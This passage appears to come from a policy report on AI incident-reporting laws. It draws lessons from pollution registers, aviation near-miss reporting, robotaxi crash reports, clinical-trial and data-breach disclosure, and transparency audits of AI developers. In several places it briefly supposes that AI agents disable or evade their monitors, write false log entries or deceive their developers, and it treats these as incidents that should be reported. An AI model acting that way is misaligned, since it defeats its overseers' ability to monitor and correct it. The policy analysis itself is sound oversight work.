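Counts of public incidents can't fill the gap. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. If each filter let through 80% of incidents, about 26% would reach the database. If companies doubled the share of incidents they detect and nothing else changed, the public count would double, and AI would appear to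 have become more dangerous.

In these models, a company is also a single decision-maker. In practice, an engineer finds the false log entries, a manager decides whether to pass them on, and a lawyer decides whether they meet the legal definition. The company can fail to report without anyone having compared the cost of reporting with the penalty for not reporting.

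## Results from public pollution registers

Since 1988, thousands of American factories have had to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law requires factories to disclose their releases but not to reduce them, so it is a good test of Kolt and colleagues' claim that outside scrutiny makes companies more careful.

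### How the Toxics Release Inventory works

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the next year. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the inventory.

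A facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. The register originally covered only manufacturing, but the EPA has since added other industries, and the list now has 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets the standard yearly thresholds:

- 25,000 pounds of a chemical that the facility manufactures or processes
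- 10,000 pounds of a chemical that it uses in any other way

These thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not on how much it releases. A plant that processes 26,000 pounds must file a form even if it releases none, while a plant that processes 24,000 pounds and releases half does not have to. Compute thresholds for AI have the same weakness, because they measure the computing power used to train a model rather than the harm the model does.

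For each chemical, the plant reports the quantity that enters the air, water and land, and a senior official certifies that the report is accurate. The plant doesn't have to install monitoring equipment for the report. It can use data it already collects under other laws or, failing that, a reasonable estimate. Forms for the previous calendar year are due on 1 July. EPA promises in *Basics of TRI Reporting* to release preliminary figures for each facility by mid-July, and anyone can look up a plant by name.

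### Did disclosure reduce pollution?

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999 while the economy grew rapidly, according to Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*, and many people credited disclosure. Its effect is hard to prove because there are no comparable figures from before the register existed, and because the law took effect nationwide at once, which left no obvious control group. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), cite a survey from the early 1990s in which facilities' two most common reasons for cutting releases were employee health and compliance with regulations.

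Share prices provide better evidence that the register revealed something new. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements don't explain, on the day the figures were first published in June 1989. Companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is about four times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53, and a company could lose that much without having broken any rule. Hamilton also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

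Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investor pressure could explain this. But unusually heavy polluters might have had both larger falls in share price and more cheap ways to cut emissions, and a comparison with industry peers doesn't rule that out.

Cohen (2001), one of the two researchers, later warned in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* against expecting other disclosure programs to repeat this success, because nobody fully understood why the register had worked. Studies of oil spills and other bad environmental news suggested that share prices fell only by the amount investors expected the company to pay in fines and cleanup costs, with no further loss for damage to its reputation. If so, publication will have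 much less effect on AI developers wherever the law makes them pay for little of the harm they cause.

Local pressure may also have mattered. Kraft and his colleagues compared trends at 11,353 facilities between 1991 and 1997. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of facilities that cut their releases to facilities that increased them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that published data has more effect where organized groups are ready to use it.

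### False improvement at the threshold

A plant can also make its reported releases disappear by dropping just below the reporting threshold. Take an invented plant that cleans machinery with a listed solvent:

| | Solvent used | Actual release | Reported release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,500 pounds | 4,000 pounds | 4,000 pounds |
| Year 2 | 9,900 pounds | 3,900 pounds | No report |

The plant's releases fell by 2.5%, but the register's figures show a fall of 100%. The plant has broken no rule, but if its managers cut their use of the solvent so that they could stop reporting, this is avoidance.

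Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much this matters using data from Massachusetts, where plants must report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state also asks plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why, but they don't have to answer. In a 2004 version of the study, about a third did. Of the plants that answered, those close to the threshold were more likely to have dropped below it while still using the chemical, and Bennear used this pattern to infer why the plants that hadn't answered stopped reporting.

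Bennear found that up to 40% of the reported decline in pollution in Massachusetts may have come from plants that no longer had to report. Bennear also found that researchers sorting plants into four groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could misplace a plant up to 45% of the time.

The 40% is a worst case for one state. If it applied to the whole country, the national decline of 46% would shrink to about 28%. The national error is probably smaller, because a few large plants account for much of the pollution. In 1999, 50 of about 21,000 facilities produced 31% of all reported releases, and plants of that size are unlikely to fall below the threshold.

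A fall in the number of AI transparency reports could be similarly misleading if developers trained more of their models with slightly less than 10^26 operations.

Governments can also weaken a register by changing who has to give full figures. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to file a short form that doesn't give the quantities released. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010), a critique of the register, cites the agency's estimate that its original proposal would save companies 165,000 hours of paperwork and still keep 99% of releases on the long form. But if a town's only chemical plant accounts for part of the other 1%, residents lose all their figures on the quantities released there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a similar point in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*.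 Congress reversed the change in 2009.

### Checking the reports against the air

Outsiders can measure a factory's air emissions because the chemicals drift off the site. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always record similar ones.

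One test of plants' pollution reports used Benford's law, a pattern in many collections of naturally occurring numbers in which about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9. Where the first digits of the monitor readings for a chemical followed a similar pattern, the first digits in the plants' reports should have too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants weren't giving accurate estimates. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, because a manager who wrote down a rough guess of 5,000 pounds every year could also distort the pattern.

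The emissions listed in pollution registers can be too low or too high. Since 2018, refineries have had to measure benzene, which causes cancer, at their fences. Oil & Gas Watch's *Refineries Under-Reported Benzene Emissions by as Much as 28-Fold* describes an analysis by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, which compared three refineries' 2019 readings with their own emissions estimates. The sample is small and the group has a position to defend, but nobody could have made the comparison without the monitors. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, looked into some alarming emissions in the register and found that they had never happened.

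Failure to report may distort the totals less than one would expect. An enforcement program in Minnesota caught many companies that hadn't filed, but they tended to be small polluters, so adding them changed the totals little. The same may not be true of AI, because a single unreported incident could be more serious than all the reported ones combined.

### Better evidence from carbon reporting

Later studies of greenhouse gases come closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies incorporated there to publish their emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The EU's carbon market already required large plants to report emissions, so figures from before the mandate were available.

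Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the control group's change from the change in the group the law affected. If UK companies had cut their emissions by 12% and the others by 4%, for example, the estimated effect would be eight percentage points. The actual estimate was a reduction of about 8% relative to the control group, with no significant change in the companies' gross margins. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so another British policy that began around the same time could bias the result.

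Tomar (2023) found a very similar effect in the United States, where facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after the government disclosed their data. The evidence suggested that this happened through benchmarking, in which facilities use their competitors' figures to judge their own performance. Benchmarking doesn't require pressure from neighbors or investors, so it might carry over to AI more easily than the other mechanisms. An engineer who learned that a competitor's agents evade monitoring half as often as their own would know that a lower rate is possible.

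An 8% effect is much smaller than the 46% fall that made the Toxics Release Inventory famous, but there is better reason to think that disclosure caused it. The effect may not last, because in September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the American program for most of the facilities it covers.

### The Aarhus model

The 1998 Aarhus Convention, a treaty joined mostly by European and Central Asian countries, gives the public a legal right to environmental information. Anyone can request it from a public authority without giving a reason, and the authority must normally answer within a month. The authority may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, but this exception doesn't cover information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. Anyone refused can have a court or another independent body review the decision.

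A right to request information is of little use if the authority has never collected it. So a 2003 protocol to the convention, the Kyiv Protocol on Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers, requires its member countries to collect yearly reports from industrial facilities on 86 pollutants and publish them online, facility by facility. If a country withholds information as confidential, its register must indicate what type of information is missing and why. The protocol also requires countries to protect employees and members of the public who report a facility's violations.

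The EU applies the convention to its own institutions. When disclosure could harm a company's commercial interests, EU law presumes an overriding public interest in releasing information on emissions into the environment, but someone who requests an AI incident report has to show that such an interest exists. Legislators could extend the presumption to AI incidents, but this would help only with what developers have to file, so the public would still learn nothing about most near misses.

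### Proposals for AI registers

Most proposals for AI registers draw on precedents other than pollution registers. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) suggested a database of AI models or incidents and pointed to federal databases of fatal road crashes and harmful drug reactions. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes registers of models, cites the registration of companies and food facilities. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. It lists the systems and their providers but does not record how often the systems fail.

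*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) is closest in subject to the pollution registers. It calls on developers to measure and disclose the environmental impact of their models at each stage of development and deployment, and on cloud companies to supply detailed data. These disclosures would inform the public about AI's use of resources but not about dangerous model behavior.

The main feature of a pollution register is a yearly figure for each named source of harm, which anyone can compare with the others. None of these proposals focuses on it. An AI version might require each developer to publish how often its agents disabled or deceived its monitoring.

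### How far the analogy holds

A pound of benzene is the same at every refinery. Incidents are much harder to count. Suppose that two invented developers publish their figures for a year:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 40 | 12 |
| Hours that agents worked | 20 million | 1 million |
| Incidents found per million hours | 2 | 12 |
| Share of logs reviewed | 10% | 100% |
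| Estimated incidents per million hours | 20 | 12 |

Developer A looks worse on the raw count but much better after adjusting for the hours its agents worked. If the logs it checked were typical, adjusting for how few it checked makes it look worse again. A register that published only the number of incidents found per million hours would therefore make the developer that checked less carefully look better. Even the full table counts trivial and grave incidents equally, much as the Toxics Release Inventory adds up pounds of chemicals that differ widely in toxicity. The two companies would also have to agree on what counts as disabling a monitor. Cohen reported that researchers often found it nearly impossible to build broad measures of environmental performance across companies.

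Training compute is easier to express as a comparable number, but it corresponds to the chemicals a plant uses, not the ones it releases.

Repeated reports would be possible, since California's large developers already file regular summaries of internal risks, though the law doesn't require comparable figures. The reports would have to be published quickly, because an AI developer may replace its best model several times in the 18 months that the EPA, according to Cohen, sometimes took to release its data in 2001.

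People who live near a polluter have a strong interest in its pollution figures. When the register expanded in 1998, news coverage of the new data lowered the sale prices of homes near the largest polluters, but only within half a mile. AI models have no equivalent group. Business customers come closest, and large ones may have more bargaining power than a town next to a refinery, but they care mainly about the products they buy. Nobody outside the company has a comparable stake in how it uses an unreleased model, though the public might bear the consequences of a serious failure.

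The lack of independent monitors is a more serious problem. Researchers could check reported lead emissions against measurements of the air because the lead had left the plant. Outsiders can test a released model or examine the logs of a company that an agent attacked, but if an agent evades its monitor on the developer's own servers, they have nothing to measure. An AI register would need inspectors or auditors with access to those servers to check developers' reports, as fence-line monitors did for benzene.

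Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to disclosure than companies might suggest. Under the U.S. Code, a plant that claims a trade secret may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical. It must still report the chemical's general class and the quantities, and show that revealing the identity would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. Anyone may petition the EPA to reject the claim. California allows AI developers much broader redactions and gives readers no similar right to challenge them.

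Companies do have some reason to worry that competitors will learn from their disclosures. A company official told Cohen that he had used public records on emissions and permits to reconstruct his own company's production process to within a few percentage points. In the invented AI register, the number of hours that agents worked could show competitors how heavily a developer relies on agents for research. To avoid this, the developer could publish only the rate of incidents and let an auditor check the hours used to calculate it.

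## Results from accident, medical and data-breach reporting

Systems for reporting accidents, medical harm and data breaches are a closer comparison to the AI incident laws than pollution registers are, because they mostly collect reports of single events rather than yearly totals. Their results vary widely. American aviation workers voluntarily submit around 10,000 safety reports a month, while the sponsors of most clinical trials in one large study missed a legal deadline for publishing their results.

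### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

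The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in April 1976. Anyone can report a hazard or a near miss to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the sender to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the sender's name, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original.

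The returned strip is a receipt, and it can save a pilot's licence. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. It may still learn of a violation from another source and record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
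- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot drifts 500 feet below the assigned altitude and corrects the error a minute later. If a controller saw it on radar and reports it, the FAA could suspend the pilot's licence, unless the pilot has a receipt showing that they filed their own report within 10 days. The FAA has therefore removed most of the risk of reporting while keeping the penalty for staying silent. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, confirms that pilots often file to obtain this waiver.

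The waiver doesn't cover accidents and crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the authorities without removing the names, and other rules require airlines to report certain accidents. American aviation therefore has a mandatory system for the worst events and a confidential one for near misses.

The confidential system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on pavement that crews could mistake for a taxiway in bad weather. NASA can't order such changes, so the system depends on airports and the FAA to act on its alerts.

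NASA concedes that nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented. Strong evidence shows that limited immunity and a neutral recipient produce near-miss reports, but the evidence that they save lives consists mostly of individual examples like the painted X.

The design has also failed elsewhere. NASA runs a similar system for American railroads. Participation was voluntary, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, some of which later withdrew because they considered the system ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports was evidently not enough to make the system succeed. Wei and Heim attribute part of aviation's success to the FAA's decision to involve the industry from the start.

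### More reports or more danger?

Aviation reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. NASA called the sharp rise in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. Much of the recovery probably reflects the return of passengers, so the count alone can't show whether NASA is right.

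The number of reports can rise because more incidents happen or because people report a larger share of them. An independent estimate of the true number of incidents can distinguish between these causes. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. When coverage is that high, better reporting can't add much, so a large increase in reports would probably mean more collisions.

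Without such an estimate, it helps to compare reports of serious harm with reports of near misses. A death is hard to hide, so reports of deaths should follow the real number fairly closely. Near-miss reports depend much more on whether people are willing to file them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Take an invented hospital that encourages its staff to report more:

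| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents without harm | 80 | 400 |
| Reports of serious harm | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 85 | 404 |

The total rose almost fivefold, but the hospital was probably no more dangerous in the second year. A fivefold rise in reports of serious harm would have been more worrying.

This comparison isn't yet possible for frontier AI. The state laws collect few reports of near misses, and the serious events they cover should be so rare that a change from zero to one would be little evidence of a trend.

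### Automated vehicles and redaction

The US system for automated vehicles is mandatory and much more public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued the rules in 2021 and explains them in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The companies named in the order must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused certain kinds of injury or damage. Since June 2025, they have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. NHTSA publishes the data for anyone to download.

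The order is stricter than California's AI law in two respects. A company must report once it receives notice of a crash that may qualify, even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it. It must also send an update if it learns something new, whereas an AI developer in California may choose whether to amend its report.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The narrative is often the only part that explains what went wrong. In February 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* could count Tesla's crashes because the company had reported them, but Tesla's narratives were still redacted.

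Three months later the narratives became public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports TechCrunch's finding that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes. One operator drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence, and another hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 miles per hour. A reader of the redacted data could easily have blamed the software for both. The redactions protected Tesla's technology, but they also prevented outsiders from telling software failures from human ones.

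Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential. It also objects that the duty to report begins only when a company receives notice. Ford monitored the performance of its driver-assistance system but had not set up the monitoring to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports would require companies to look for crashes if they have the technical means to detect them. The same argument applies to AI developers that store their agents' logs but don't review them.

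Crash counts reported under the order can also make companies that monitor their cars closely look less safe to careless readers. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links to its cars may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the public can't calculate a crash rate from this data.

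### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco and seriously injured her. NHTSA's crash-reporting order at the time required a first report within one day and another within ten. Cruise filed both but did not mention the dragging in either. According to its later consent order with NHTSA, Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November, a month after the crash.

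NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed both reports. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise replied that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith and had supplied additional detail in four reports. In a settlement, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for future compliance. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that Cruise also agreed to meet NHTSA officials every quarter.

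The penalty was probably the least serious consequence for Cruise. California withdrew the company's permission to operate without drivers, and Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*, Associated Press). It is hard to say how much of this was due to the omission. California's regulators said the cars posed a danger to the public, and a candid report might have led them to the same conclusion sooner.

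NHTSA discovered the omission by watching crash video it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). To find it, the agency needed the power to request raw evidence and a reason to do so. It had a reason because the crash happened on a public street and had a victim.

NHTSA's order required details of what happened before, during and after a crash, so leaving out the dragging made the reports incomplete. The state AI laws require only a short, plain statement describing the incident. If a developer reported that its coding agent had switched off a monitor but left out the false log entries, the attorney general would find it harder to prove the report deficient.

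### Clinical trials: a deadline that few enforced

Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results there, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Companies and universities had often left disappointing trials unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were.

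*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and at any point for 64%, which left about 1,500 trials with no reported results. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, even though companies usually have more to lose from a bad result. This suggests that poor administration caused many of the late results.

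The study attributed the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. The statute allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, but only if the sponsor fails to correct the violation within 30 days of an official notice. Without a notice, a sponsor can owe at most $10,000 in total. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first notice in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed reporting rules took effect, so no sponsor with late results faced the daily fine before then.

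Sponsors had to register each clinical trial in advance, so researchers knew which results were missing and who owed them. No AI incident law creates a comparable register.

### Medical devices: an exemption from public view

Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a searchable database. Doctors and patients can report too. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central system because the law requires it.

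For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This spared the agency a lot of repetitive paperwork, but the summaries did not appear in the public database, and few doctors knew they existed.

Jewett (2019) revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to a hidden FDA database since 2016. In 2016, for example, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. The FDA ended the hidden reporting program later in 2019 and released the old reports.

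The exemption may have been worse than having no public database, because surgeons who found 84 reports had reason to think that staplers rarely failed. Without a database, they would have known that the risk was uncertain.

Open data can also reveal dangers that regulators miss. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes RADAR, a partnership of academic researchers that investigated reports of harm from medicines. RADAR found adverse reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed, and the FDA changed warning labels as a result.

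### Data breaches: measured benefits and a cover-up

The best evidence that reporting individual incidents reduces harm comes from data breaches. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been stolen, so researchers could compare states that already had such a law with those that did not.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this difference and consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Notified customers can cancel their cards or watch for fraud, and the embarrassment of having to notify them gives companies a reason to protect their data.

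Later work gives a somewhat larger figure for a different rule. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1%. Complaints are an imperfect measure. Many victims never complain, and a breach notice may prompt complaints from people who otherwise wouldn't have made one, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

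Kesari also measured the effect of closing a loophole. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, since thieves can't normally read it. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had taken data on about 57 million of its users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for finding security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach a year later.

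Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states, nearly 1,500 times what it had paid the hackers. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. A settlement that large and the risk of a criminal record probably deter concealment more than California's $1 million maximum penalty for AI developers. But Uber and Sullivan faced these penalties only because the company's new managers decided to disclose the breach their predecessors had concealed.

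Uber concealed a theft by presenting it as a security test, and an AI developer could try something similar. The state AI laws exempt deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer that wanted to hide an incident might describe ordinary work as an evaluation after the fact. Dated records of planned evaluations would make that harder.

### Which features carry over to AI

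Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and healthcare. Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 reporting systems and 21 studies of how well such systems work. Both groups favor combining mandatory reports of severe events with voluntary reports of lesser ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes a similar recommendation and would add reports from the public and an independent board to investigate major incidents. It found that because healthcare relied on voluntary reporting, some incidents were left out and researchers could not compare the data.

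The state AI laws have the mandatory half of this design, but they lack several features that helped elsewhere:

| Feature | Where it exists | State AI incident laws |
|---|---|---|
| Report due before the company has verified the event | Automated vehicles | New York and Illinois, on reasonable belief; unclear in California |
| Duty to update the report | Automated vehicles | No |
| Public can see what is overdue | Clinical trials | No |
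| Notice to the people affected | Data breaches | No |
| Recipient that can't punish and keeps names from the regulator | Aviation | No |
| Waiver of penalties for prompt reports | Aviation | No |

The first three would be fairly easy to copy. However, a list of overdue reports would work only for regular filings, such as California's quarterly risk summaries, because an agency can't list an incident it doesn't know about.

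Definitions of what must be reported need more care. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of severe events so that trivial reports don't overwhelm the agency. The state laws are narrow, but narrow rules can still be vague. Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA's rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered in misleading language or claimed that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the same problem. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether a deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

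Aviation's immunity for those who report incidents would not transfer easily to AI developers. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has usually broken a rule and could lose a licence, so a waiver is valuable. But a near miss at an AI developer usually breaks no rule, so the government has no penalty to waive. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report promptly and openly, except those that were wilfully negligent. For near misses, that protection would probably have to cover private lawsuits, unless legislators first created a duty that companies could breach.

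The FAA's conditions also suit individuals better than companies. A careful pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a developer whose agents work millions of hours a year might commit one in the first month and lose its immunity for the next five years. Without a condition like this, though, a company could keep reporting the same failure without fixing it.

An AI engineer could report to a neutral agency, as a pilot does, but the engineer mainly fears the employer, and a regulator's promise doesn't stop the employer from firing them. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs in partnership with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Removing names from reports would also protect an AI engineer less than a pilot, because so few companies train frontier models.

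A neutral agency would need people who can understand the reports. NASA's analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience and can phone a pilot to ask a precise question. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, and Gailmard and colleagues describe it as underfunded and understaffed. It would also have to compete for staff with the companies whose reports it would read.

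## Audits of what AI developers publish

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure laws on pollution and identity theft, but nobody has yet measured whether such laws make AI developers safer. Anyone can, however, count the documents companies publish and grade their contents. A New York City law on hiring software was one of the first that researchers tested this way.

### New York City's hiring law

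New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers in the city that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, they have had to commission an independent bias audit of each tool every year, post the results, and notify candidates that they use the tool. The audit compares outcomes by race and gender. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

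Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found few audit reports. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a study that found only 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

These counts can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. If a retailer uses software to rank applicants but a manager reads every application, the retailer might reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. Another retailer might post nothing because it has no such software, and a third because it is ignoring the law. A researcher couldn't tell the three apart from their websites.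 Estimating the rate of violations would require knowing how many employers had to publish a report, and there is no public list of them.

Regulators can ask employers questions that researchers can't, but this made little difference in New York. The state comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances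 of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

According to the comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Even the state's figure counts only potential violations.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known audit of AI developers, covers far more than the law requires. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses the compute used in the final training run, the main sources of its data, and the outside parties that tested the model before release.

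| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 test was harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Fewer companies also cooperated, and one that declined said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

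Comparing companies is more informative, because they all faced the same new questions. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may explain part of its fall. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training its model with 6 × 10^23 operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure for training compute.

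Companies disclosed least about what goes into their models. The index has 34 indicators on these inputs, including 20 on data and nine on compute, and the average company satisfied about nine of the 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three, and Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Nine of the 13 companies named the supplier of their computing power, which doesn't show how much they used. No large majority satisfied any of the other 33 indicators.

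Companies had no legal duty to publish most of the information the index covers, including training compute, so these low scores are not evidence of illegal conduct.

The 2025 edition added an indicator for whether a developer discloses major security incidents involving its model and another for misuse incidents. Both belong to a new group on monitoring after release, so they have no earlier scores for comparison. Neither specifically covers a model that deceived its own developer, the one kind of near miss that the American state laws can cover.

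A high score partly reflects a company's effort. After the researchers sent out provisional scores, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. The index also gives credit to a company that says it lacks some information and names the supplier that has it, so a point doesn't always mean the public learned the fact in question.

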